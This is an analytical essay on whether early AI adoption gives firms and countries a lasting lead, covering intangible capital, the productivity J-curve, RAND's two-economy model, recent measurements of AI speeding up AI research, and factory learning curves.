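# Accumulated Know-How, Data and Installed Systems as a Source of Lasting AI Advantage

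## The argument for a slow but lasting AI advantage

Artificial intelligence (AI) seldom raises a firm's output immediately. Staff have to learn to use it, someone has to clean up the records it draws on, and managers have to work out which decisions to leave to it. Earlier technologies were slow to raise output for much the same reason. Much of the American productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that firms had invested in during the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report.

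The delay could make a head start in AI matter less or more, both for firms and for countries. If AI produces benefits only after years of reorganization, a head start of some months may hardly matter, since everyone else has years to catch up. Or it may matter more, because the early adopter spends those years accumulating know-how, data and working systems that a latecomer will lack. The answer depends on whether what the early adopter builds will last and whether others can get it cheaply.

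Business writers took the second view early on. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Early adopters of AI will share a global profit pool*, by researchers at the McKinsey Global Institute, used a simulation of AI's spread to warn that waiting much longer could be a costly mistake. An interview in Chief Executive's *Gen AI's Most Underrated Strategic Risk?* gives the example of two law firms that started early, Allen & Overy and Wilson Sonsini. The interviewee doubts that a "fast follower" could do as well, because the technology will improve for everybody but each firm has to curate its own data and change its own culture. This is thin evidence for a lasting lead, since a simulation's results follow from its assumptions and the example of two early starters doesn't show how long their rivals will need to catch up.

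### What accumulates

A general-purpose technology is one that firms use across most of the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) defined the term this way in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, with the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer in mind. In an insurance office, for example, payroll clerks, claims handlers and sales staff all use computers, which get faster with each generation and have made possible new products such as the instant online quote.

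Users of a general-purpose technology still have to invent a good deal themselves, such as the online quote, which did not come from the computer maker. What they create is mostly intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, data, skills, designs and ways of working. The insurer's claims software and the training of the people who run it are both examples. Economists treat these as capital because the firm pays for them once and benefits for years, as it does with a building.

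Organization capital is the part of a firm's intangible capital made up of know-how embedded in its processes, systems and teams. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, describe it as durable, firm-specific knowledge that comes from learning by doing, which is the efficiency gained through accumulated production or use. Suppose the insurer finds over two years that its AI model handles windscreen claims well but misreads water damage, so it rewrites its procedures to send every water claim to a person. Any competitor can buy the model, but the procedures and the reasons behind them are part of the insurer's organization capital.

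Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. If two offices have the same staff and computers, and one settles 110 claims a day while the other settles 100, the first has 10% higher TFP. Economists calculate TFP from the output left over after they have accounted for the labour and capital they can count. A good set of procedures is also an input, but they don't count it, so its contribution is included in TFP.

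### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) built a model around this gap in the accounts. Syverson gives an example in a 2026 essay on AI and productivity. If a firm pays a team of employees to put up an office building, statisticians record the wages as a cost and the building as output. If it pays the same team to redesign the organization around AI, statisticians still record the wages but mostly record no output.

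For example, an insurer might have 100 employees who produce $10 million of claims work a year. If it moves 10 of them to redesigning the work around AI for three years, it gives up $1 million of claims work each year. From the fourth year, all 100 are back on claims, and the new procedures add $600,000 a year for as long as they last. That is a 20% yearly return on the $3 million the insurer gave up to build them.

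| | Before | Years 1–3 | From year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims work (counted) | $10.0m | $9.0m | $10.6m |
| New procedures built that year (not counted) | $0 | $1.0m | $0 |
| Measured productivity, before = 100 | 100 | 90 | 106 |
| True productivity, before = 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

True productivity stays constant throughout. In the first three years the employees produce as much as ever, but part of their output goes unrecorded. Afterwards the extra $600,000 is the normal return on a $3 million asset. Because that asset is not counted among the inputs, the firm seems to have become more efficient. Measured productivity therefore falls below the true level at first and later rises above it, and this shape gives the J-curve its name.

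In the model, total output is the output statisticians count, Y, plus new intangible investment, I_U, valued at its price φ:

$$Y + \phi I_U = A^{*}F^{*}(K, U, L)$$

K is ordinary capital, L is labour, U is the stock of uncounted intangible capital and A* is true TFP. The error in measured TFP growth then has three parts:

$$g_A - g_{A^{*}} = -\eta\,(s_K g_K + s_L g_L) + (1-\eta)\,s_U g_U + g_{(1-\eta)}$$

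Here g is a growth rate, η is the share of true output that goes uncounted, and each s is what an input earns as a share of counted output. The first part is negative because some of the growth in labour and ordinary capital goes into making uncounted assets. The second is positive once the hidden stock is growing and contributing to ordinary output. The third reflects any change in the counted share. In the insurer's first year, that share drops from 100% to 90%, which accounts for the entire measured fall. The errors arrive in this order because a firm has to build a new asset before it can use it, not because the algebra requires it.

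Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer the size of the hidden capital stock from share prices. When investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the excess may reflect assets that accountants missed. Across listed American companies, each dollar of recorded research and development was associated with roughly two dollars of market value, which implies about one dollar of hidden capital. The economists lacked comparable company data for computer hardware and software, so they assumed ten dollars of market value per recorded dollar, somewhat below an earlier estimate of about twelve. On that assumption, counting the intangibles tied to hardware and software puts the level of American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. Most of the difference comes from software.

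That result depends heavily on the ten-to-one ratio, and lower ratios shrink it considerably. The model also assumes competitive markets, so if investors expect some firms to earn monopoly profits, the method will wrongly count those profits as know-how. Even if the 15.9% figure is right, it covers the whole economy and doesn't show which firms own the hidden assets or how long they benefit. The paper only suggests, near the end, that its framework might help explain the gap between the most productive firms and the typical one.

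Nobody can yet place AI on the curve with much confidence. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, suggests that the economy may be on the descending part, and early data from American plants also point to losses before gains. Syverson thinks it is too early to know. American output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, against 1.5% in the 2010s, but the acceleration began when AI investment was still small, so AI is unlikely to have started it alone. He adds that for other technologies, the period in which official figures understate productivity could last well over a decade. An early adopter could therefore look unproductive for years while it builds something valuable, and the official figures would not distinguish it from one that is simply unproductive.

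### Slow diffusion as a reason to expect no decisive lead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude from the delay that AI is "normal technology", meaning that people should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies such as electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint 2025 paper, Narayanan separates four stages: new methods, products that use them, early adoption, and the adaptation of people and institutions. Each stage has its own speed limit. A better language model speeds up the first stage but may do little for the last, in which a hospital has to retrain its staff or a legislature has to change a law.

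Narayanan and Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues against the idea that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) would dominate the world. They expect AI's diffusion through the economy to take decades. They also expect the knowledge behind AI models to spread quickly, since hundreds of thousands of technologists have it, mostly in private companies, which cannot keep secrets on that scale. In May 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and they think a lead of months matters little "in a game of decades".

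Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests more on history than on features particular to AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so progress in the models is hardly evidence against their case. Only data on adoption and its results could settle the matter. A critic objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones. That seems right, but this concerns the size of the change, and a large change could still reach every country at about the same time.

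Even *AGI is not a milestone*, which denies that a country can keep a long lead in inventing AI, gives reasons to think a lead in using it could last. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the country that better enables diffusion will gain, that China trailed the United States in digitization, cloud computing and workforce training, and that no government can fix such things overnight. If the conditions for using AI well take decades to build, a country that has already built them may be ahead for a long time.

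### Seven premises

That last thought is the core of the argument for a slow but lasting advantage. In full it needs these premises:

1. AI's returns depend on complementary intangible capital. The J-curve model makes this plausible by analogy with computers, and Babina and colleagues offer direct support: they trace recent productivity gains at firms that invest in AI to the jobs that build organization capital.

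2. Early use of AI builds more of that capital. In a summary of the same research, Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, reports that 58% of AI jobs build organization capital, against 31% of other jobs. But those are specialist posts, and many firms just subscribe to a service. Baslandze, McClure and colleagues, who surveyed corporate executives, found little growth in capital per worker at the typical firm and concluded that adopting AI "mostly involves renting intangible capital". A firm that rents may have little to show for its early start.

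3. The stock helps to build further stock. The insurer's record of past mistakes, say, makes its next AI system cheaper to design. The consultancy Bain sells this idea in Bain & Company's *Turn Artificial Intelligence into Proprietary Intelligence*, where the best firms learn from each deployment and the distance to their followers widens. There is some evidence the other way. By the account of the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, the productivity gains from AI were especially strong at firms that began with less organization capital, which looks more like catching up.

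4. Rivals cannot cheaply copy or buy what the early adopter has built. They might hire its staff, or wait until a software vendor has packaged the lessons. McKinsey's *The operating model advantage* is sceptical here, and expects many efficiency gains to become something that every competitor has.

5. The stock does not become obsolete too fast. If next year's model reads water damage correctly, the insurer's special procedure for water claims is worth nothing, however much it cost to learn.

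6. Firms' leads add up to a national lead. The Council of Economic Advisers ask whether AI could bring a second "Great Divergence" between countries, like the one that followed the Industrial Revolution. Firm-level leads alone would not bring it about. If every country has its own leaders and laggards in similar proportions, firms can be far apart while countries stay level.

7. A national productivity lead brings power. Here too there is a step in between. CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, makes the point about AGI: a state that built it would still have to apply it to gain wealth or influence.

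### Which premises a lasting lead needs

Much of the disagreement comes from people defending different versions of the conclusion. For one firm to keep a constant lead over another after its head start has ended, premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 have to hold. AI has to depend on intangible capital, early use has to build that capital, and the capital must be hard to get elsewhere and slow to lose its value. Only a growing lead requires premise 3, that firms learn faster when they have already learned a lot. This effect has to be strong enough to outweigh both the loss of value of old know-how and diminishing returns.

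If know-how loses any value over time, and the leader and the follower add the same amount each year, the gap between them shrinks. To keep its lead constant, the leader has to add more than the follower does, and a weak form of premise 3 is one way this could happen. Premise 5 therefore matters for every version of the argument.

The argument also needs premise 6 to conclude that one country's lead over another will persist, and premise 7 to conclude anything about power. RAND, an American policy research organization, has modelled the most ambitious version of the argument, in which economic feedback widens a country's lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

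An argument with many premises can be unlikely to hold even when each premise is likely. If each premise here has an 80% chance of being true and the premises are independent, the chance of a persistent lead between firms is about 41%, and the chance of a growing lead that ends in national power is about 21%. But the premises are not independent, and premise 4 can fail between firms while holding between countries. Suppose that engineers who change jobs take their know-how from one American firm to another but rarely take it abroad. Economists call it a spillover when knowledge reaches others without their paying its full cost. No American firm would then keep its lead for long, but the United States might still keep one over other countries.

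## When a lead fades, persists or grows

A firm can accumulate know-how for years without getting further ahead of its rivals. Suppose two insurers each add 10 units of know-how a year and lose 20% of what they have, because staff leave, people forget and some lessons go out of date. One starts using AI three years before the other. It has 10 units after one year, 18 after two and 24.4 after three, when the second insurer starts from nothing.

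From then on, both insurers add 10 units a year, so only the losses change the gap between them. Each loses 20% of its stock a year, so the early insurer, with the larger stock, loses more, and the gap shrinks by a fifth annually. The lead is 8.0 units five years after the second insurer starts and 2.6 units after ten. The early insurer's stock grows throughout, but both stocks approach a ceiling of 50 units, where annual losses equal annual additions.

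This lead fades, but it may still be worth having, since the early insurer works more efficiently than its rival for several years.

The result changes if know-how helps a firm to produce more know-how, as premise 3 holds. Say that each unit of stock lets a firm add another *s* units a year on top of the usual 10. If G is the gap between the two firms, then

$$G_{t+1} = (0.8 + s)\,G_t$$

| Extra know-how per unit of stock (*s*) | Lead when the second firm starts | Five years later | Ten years later | Type of lead |
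|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.4 | 8.0 | 2.6 | Fading |
| 0.1 | 27.1 | 16.0 | 9.4 | Fading |
| 0.2 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | Persistent |
| 0.3 | 33.1 | 53.3 | 85.9 | Growing |

The lead grows only if *s* is above 0.2, the share of its value that know-how loses each year. If know-how lost 40% of its value a year, *s* would have to exceed 0.4. A lead can therefore fade even when there is some feedback.

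A lead can also grow in units while shrinking as a ratio. With *s* at 0.3, the early firm has 1.87 times its rival's know-how five years after the rival starts, and 1.54 times after ten. Both firms' know-how eventually grows by 10% a year, so the ratio settles at about 1.33 while the gap in units keeps widening. To increase the ratio, the early firm has to grow its know-how by a higher percentage than its rival year after year, which is much harder than widening the gap in units.

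Diminishing returns can end the growth as well. An insurer probably learns more from its first thousand corrected claims than from the next thousand, so *s* is unlikely to stay at 0.3 as the stock grows. Suppose instead that the extra know-how a firm adds each year is four times the square root of its stock, so that quadrupling the stock only doubles the extra. The early insurer is then 57 units ahead when its rival starts, and the lead grows to 89 units over the next four years. After that, the extra know-how the early insurer gains from being ahead is less than the extra it loses, and the lead falls to 64 units by the tenth year. Both firms eventually approach the same ceiling of about 495 units. Someone who saw only the first four years might wrongly expect the lead to keep growing.

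### RAND's model of two economies

Several gaps can exist between countries at once, and each can widen the others. Sytsma (2026) modelled this for RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, using two blocs, a leader and a follower, that both use AGI. The title is Sytsma's term for a self-widening lead that the follower can no longer undo. It adapts "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow world domination.

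Sytsma tracks three gaps. The technology gap, Δx, is how much better the leader's technology is. The deployment gap, Δz, is the leader's advantage in the effective labour it gets from using AI. The hardware gap, Δh, is its advantage in computing capacity for running AI. All three are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0 means parity and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. A growing gap in this model therefore means a growing ratio, which is the more demanding kind of growing gap.

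With a dot for the change per year, the equations are:

$$\dot{\Delta x} = \phi + \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\dot{\Delta z} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z - \tau\,\max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\ 0)$$

$$\dot{\Delta h} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\,\Delta h$$

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative λ shrinks the gap, as depreciation did for the insurers, and a value of −0.14 halves it in about five years. Sytsma always makes λz and λh negative. The technology term λx can be negative, if the follower catches up by copying, or positive, if better AI helps the leader build still better AI.

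The other terms link the gaps. The leader learns from deployment how to improve its technology, with strength β, and better technology makes wider deployment worthwhile, with strength ρ. The leader also spends part of its extra income, Δy, on hardware, with strength μ. If the leader wants to deploy more AI than it has chips for, τ limits deployment, and the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

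Suppose that hardware is plentiful, the head start is over and λx is negative. Can the lead still grow? If the technology gap stayed where it was, the deployment gap would settle at the point where the pull of better technology balances its own decay, which is ρ/|λz| times the technology gap. Learning from that deployment adds βρ/|λz| times the technology gap each year, while copying removes |λx| times the gap. The lead therefore grows if

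$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

Both decay rates are negative, so their product is positive, but it is small. If both are −0.2, their product is 0.04, and β times ρ exceeds that when each is just over 0.2. A lead could therefore grow without self-improving AI, through what Sytsma calls the development flywheel.

When chips are scarce, the leader's learning depends on how fast it can add hardware, and the condition becomes

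$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

A lead can grow when the leader spends its extra income on chips, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more. A chip shortage can then protect the leader, because the follower has less money to spend on scarce chips.

Sytsma illustrates the model with four scenarios. In the "scaling wall", feedback is weak and every advantage decays quickly. In the "development flywheel", advantages decay almost as quickly but deployment and learning reinforce each other strongly. The "stable gap" lies between these, and the "intelligence explosion" has a positive λx. Putting the scenarios' values into the two conditions gives:

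| Scenario | βρ | λxλz | βμ | λx(λh + μ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | 0.0005 | 0.060 | Gap closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | 0.010 | 0.015 | Gap stays bounded |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Gap grows |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.015 | 0.005 | Gap grows |

In the stable-gap case, βρ is more than three times the threshold, so with plentiful chips the gap, measured in logs, would grow and eventually double about every five years. Only the hardware limit prevents this, since 0.010 is less than 0.015. Under that limit the gap shrinks, but it takes about 30 years to halve, so for most purposes the lead persists.

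### The simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The simulations covered four head-start lengths and two speeds at which investment follows productivity.

The equations implied convergence in about a fifth of the runs. In 2,024 runs, or 51%, the leader was at least a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years. Getting that far ahead from parity requires growing about 26 percentage points a year faster than the rival. Of these runs, 1,942 had self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive λx. In another 80, the lead grew through reinvestment in hardware, and in only 2 through deployment and learning alone.

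The remaining 28% of runs were also divergent, but the leader's income at year 20 was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantages because in the model's equations the gap would keep widening indefinitely. A 30% income lead after two decades does not seem decisive, and over a longer period the assumption that nothing else changes becomes less believable.

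Lengthening the leader's head start from 3 months to 24 barely changed the share of runs that converged, which stayed between 20% and 24%. This follows from the equations, just as the insurers' yearly multiplier of 0.8 + *s* does not depend on when each one started. A longer head start did make the divergent runs more extreme. With fast investment, the share that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% to 62%. If the model is right, a few months' lead matters a great deal where feedback is strong but very little where it is weak.

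The accumulation routes are also slower. Sytsma's shorter online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to reach the hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it.

### What a follower could still do

Sytsma then took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower intervene once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's ability to expand its hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

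| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

A lead built on accumulation is apparently much easier to stop, because it depends on a chain of steps and a policy can weaken several of them. However, the right-hand column rests on only about 80 runs, and preventing a hundredfold gap is a lenient standard, since a follower 60 times poorer than the leader would count as a success. Strong denial kept the gap below fiftyfold in 86% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology.

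The results in the other column are poor partly because the simulated policies were small. Strong denial subtracts 0.06 from λx, which can be up to 0.5, so it seldom makes a positive λx negative. It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would impose such controls on the leader.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap in about a quarter of runs if it began early, and that share fell quickly with delay. The conclusion holds less well for leads built on accumulation, where strong denial worked about equally well from any of the earlier starting points and timing mattered mainly for weaker forms of denial.

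### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The simulation shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew every value uniformly from its range, which treats a λx of 0.4 as just as likely as one of −0.2. The range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of it is positive. In this model a positive λx always leads to divergence, whatever the other values, so the choice of range alone ensured that well over half of the runs would diverge.

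For a reader who thinks that AI knowledge spreads faster than leads compound, only the runs with a negative λx are relevant. There should be about 1,500 of them. More than half converged, roughly 840, and these are all of the convergent runs. Only 82, or about 5%, reached a hundredfold gap, and the rest diverged more slowly. On this reading, it is quite possible in the model for a lead to grow without self-improving AI, though it rarely becomes overwhelming.

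Sytsma acknowledges that the two learning terms, β and ρ, have no empirical basis, and lets each vary from 0 to 1. This range makes the flywheel condition easy to meet. At the midpoint of the sampled decay rates, about 85% of random pairs of β and ρ satisfy it, so pure flywheels are rare mainly because growing deployment runs into the hardware limit. When hardware limits deployment and the other values are at their midpoints, β has to exceed about 0.53. At that value, a leader with 10% more AI hardware in use would gain about 5% a year on its rival in technology quality from experience alone. Economists have measured learning by doing in factories, but they have no comparable measurement for an economy that uses AGI.

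Sytsma also assumes that AI replaces human labour perfectly. This removes the diminishing returns that set in when a firm has plenty of AI but too few people to check its work or deal with customers. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption and finds that as long as people do most of the work, extra deployment adds less to output and the feedback through deployment is weaker. The feedback approaches full strength only once AI does most of the work. The model therefore describes a later stage than that of an insurer still cleaning up its records, and it is little help in judging whether today's early adopters are building a lasting lead.

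The equations are also linear, so a gap ten times as large decays at the same percentage rate. In reality, a large gap may give the follower more to copy and more reason to copy it. Sytsma notes that if catching up gets easier as the gap widens, the gap converges to a very large but finite size instead of growing without limit. The model has no third countries or alliances, and no trade in goods through which a follower might benefit from the leader's AI.

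The top of the range for λx is mostly a judgement. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research could make AI software improve about four times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress counts toward the quality of a country's technology, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying by the follower. This gives 0.53, which is rounded down to 0.5. If only a tenth of the extra speed survived, the result would be 0.21.

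This calculation has another problem. A leader whose research is always four times as fast pulls away at a steady rate, but a positive λx requires the leader to pull away faster the further ahead it is.

### Is AI research self-reinforcing?

The outcome depends mostly on the sign of λx, which reflects two opposing forces. Better AI may speed up the leader's research, while copying lets the follower catch up. AI companies have recently begun to publish measurements relevant to the first force.

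In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies track how much of their research AI performs. Campbell (2026) reports Anthropic's own figure of 26% in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's models, and the same method put the share at under 1% in February.

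OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research organization used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. But more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures, because the work hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing power will remain a limit.

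OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) provided a second set of measurements in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If a model improves only when every step goes right, a weakness at one step can hold back the whole process.

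Shares of tasks don't show how much faster the research itself goes. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a group that evaluates AI models, and its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. The main findings, as set out in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), are these:

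- Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.
- On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
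- AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though METR calls this a guess.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little human help. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he says a naive extrapolation puts that point less than a year away.

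One reason for doubt is that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which real research often lacks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that AI in September could do tasks almost 27 hours long with 80% reliability, but the figure from OpenAI's internal data works out at about 12 minutes. This gap is a reason not to extrapolate the benchmarks far, although it doesn't contradict METR's finding that progress has sped up.

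Speeding up researchers also speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double. Anthropic had put the requirement at around 40 times, by the same post's reckoning. One reason is that some other step becomes the constraint. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. These are the diminishing returns that eventually ended the insurer's growing lead. They don't rule out a positive λx, but each further doubling of progress would need a much larger gain in researchers' speed.

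Even a clear acceleration at one company would not establish the sign of λx, which concerns the gap between rivals. Suppose a leading lab gains 10 points a year on some index and a rival is six months behind, so the gap is 5 points. If AI doubles the pace of both and the rival stays six months behind, the gap grows to 10 points and then stays there. For the gap to keep growing, progress has to keep accelerating or the rival has to fall further behind in time.

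The published figures provide little information about this comparison. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR does not suggest that Anthropic is pulling away from other developers.

There is even less evidence on copying. According to Sytsma's summary, the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost in January 2025, despite American export controls. That suggests a negative λx, but it happened before the acceleration that METR measured. A more recent hint comes from METR's report, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic did this to protect "confidential information that could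 accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals lack some of what it knows and could use it if they had it.

I think that AI now speeds up AI research substantially and that nobody has shown whether this happens faster than rivals catch up.

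## Learning from production experience, and forgetting it

Most of what economists know about learning by doing comes from factories, where they can count how many units a producer has made and measure what each one cost. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that labour costs per plane fell by about 20% each time the number of planes built doubled, a relationship now known as a learning curve. The economist Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into growth theory in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962).

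The usual formula is

$$c(Q) = c(1)\,Q^{-b}$$

Q is the producer's total output so far, c(Q) is the cost of the latest unit, and b sets how steeply costs fall. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2 to the power −b, so a 20% fall per doubling means that b is about 0.322. At that rate, if the first plane takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. The first doubling requires one extra plane, but the doubling from 512 to 1,024 requires 512.

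This slowdown limits the value of a head start. Suppose two factories have the same 20% learning curve and neither learns from the other. One makes 1,000 units in the year before the other opens. In the first case below, each then makes 1,000 units a year. In the second, the early factory makes 2,000 a year and the later one makes 1,000.

| Years after the later factory opens | Its extra cost per unit, if both make the same amount | Its extra cost per unit, if the early factory makes twice as much |
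|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 34% |
| 4 | 7% | 30% |
| 8 | 4% | 27% |
| 16 | 2% | 26% |

With equal output, the early factory has twice its rival's experience after one year but only 6% more after sixteen, so its cost advantage almost disappears. If the early factory keeps two thirds of the market, it always has at least twice the experience, and the later factory's costs stay at least 25% higher. The head start itself fades in both cases, and it has a lasting effect only if it helps the early factory win a larger share of later production, for example because lower costs allow lower prices.

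### Experience or investment

A falling cost curve doesn't prove that a firm learned from production itself. Jovanovic (1995) reports gains from experience that range from a few percentage points in some individual activities to tenfold in group activities such as assembling airframes. But he warns that much of this apparent learning comes from costly investment at the start, when a firm trains its workforce, assigns extra engineers and gets new equipment running. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* makes a stronger claim about chip factories, attributing the learning curve to deliberate work on raising yields and cutting costs, with volume alone contributing little.

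If engineers and training bring costs down, a latecomer can lower its costs by paying for them too, without first producing as much as the leader has. It probably still has to make some chips, since engineers need faulty ones to study.

### Forgetting

Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examined the labour needed to build Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. The hours per plane fell at first, as Wright would have expected, but rose again when demand slumped in the 1970s and Lockheed slowed production. An ordinary learning curve can't explain that rise, because it measures experience by cumulative output, which never falls. Benkard therefore allowed experience to decay, and estimated that Lockheed lost about 39% of its accumulated experience each year. Experience with one version of the plane also carried over only partly to another.

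A loss of 39% a year is about 4% a month. If a factory's output is steady, its experience levels off at about 25 months' worth of production. Only 8% of the experience from a one-year head start would be left five years later. At the two insurers, which lost 20% a year, 33% would be left.

Aircraft production may be an extreme case. Lockheed built few planes, relied heavily on skilled manual work and laid people off when orders fell. Benkard's estimate therefore includes know-how lost when workers left as well as what the remaining workers forgot.

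A car plant retained its knowledge much better. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) used detailed records from a major carmaker's assembly plant. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks of production. The plant then added a second shift, whose defect rate was about as low as the first shift's from the beginning. Levitt and colleagues concluded that the workers were important in the learning but did not retain most of the knowledge, which fits with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, if workers on the first shift found that a door didn't fit, an engineer could adjust the tool that fitted it, and the second shift would avoid the problem.

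This is only one plant, and knowledge that passes between shifts within weeks might still not survive a long stoppage. But the contrast with Lockheed suggests that the rate of loss depends on where a firm keeps its know-how. An insurer whose AI expertise is held by three employees may lose it as quickly as Lockheed did, but their departure matters less if they have built what they know into the claims system.

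### How much rivals learn

The factories in the table learned nothing from each other, which is rare. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how much producers of computer memory chips learned from their rivals. When a chip first goes into production, as much as 90% of output can be faulty, and experience can reduce that to under 10%. Irwin and Klenow used quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chips. They had no figures for each firm's costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares using a standard model of competition.

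Costs fell by an average of 20% per doubling of experience. Irwin and Klenow defined a firm's experience as

$$E_i = Q_i + \alpha\,(Q_c - Q_i) + \gamma\,(Q_w - Q_c)$$

where the three Qs are the cumulative output of the firm, its country and the world. If α is 0.5, a chip made by another firm in the same country teaches half as much as one the firm makes itself, and γ is the same measure for foreign chips. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ. A firm therefore learned about three times as much from a chip of its own as from a rival's, and it made no difference whether the rival was at home or abroad. But the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so in total firms learned more from others than from themselves.

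Spillovers of this size would greatly reduce the early factory's advantage. If the early factory makes twice as much as its rival, and each factory learns 0.3 times as much from a unit the other makes as from one of its own, the rival's costs eventually settle at about 12% above the early factory's, compared with 25% when neither learns from the other.

Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge passed between firms. Engineers may have taken it with them when they changed jobs, or firms may have traded it in joint ventures. The effect of experience is also difficult to separate from the effect of time. When they allowed for a time trend, the estimated learning rate for one-megabit chips dropped from 18% to 1%, although the results for most other generations held up.

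Irwin and Klenow also asked whether experience with one generation of chips helped with the next, and found an appreciable effect in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved to 64-kilobit chips, seven new firms entered without experience of the previous generation, while five others left. Each generation lasted only three to five years, so they expected any gains from government support for the industry to be short-lived.

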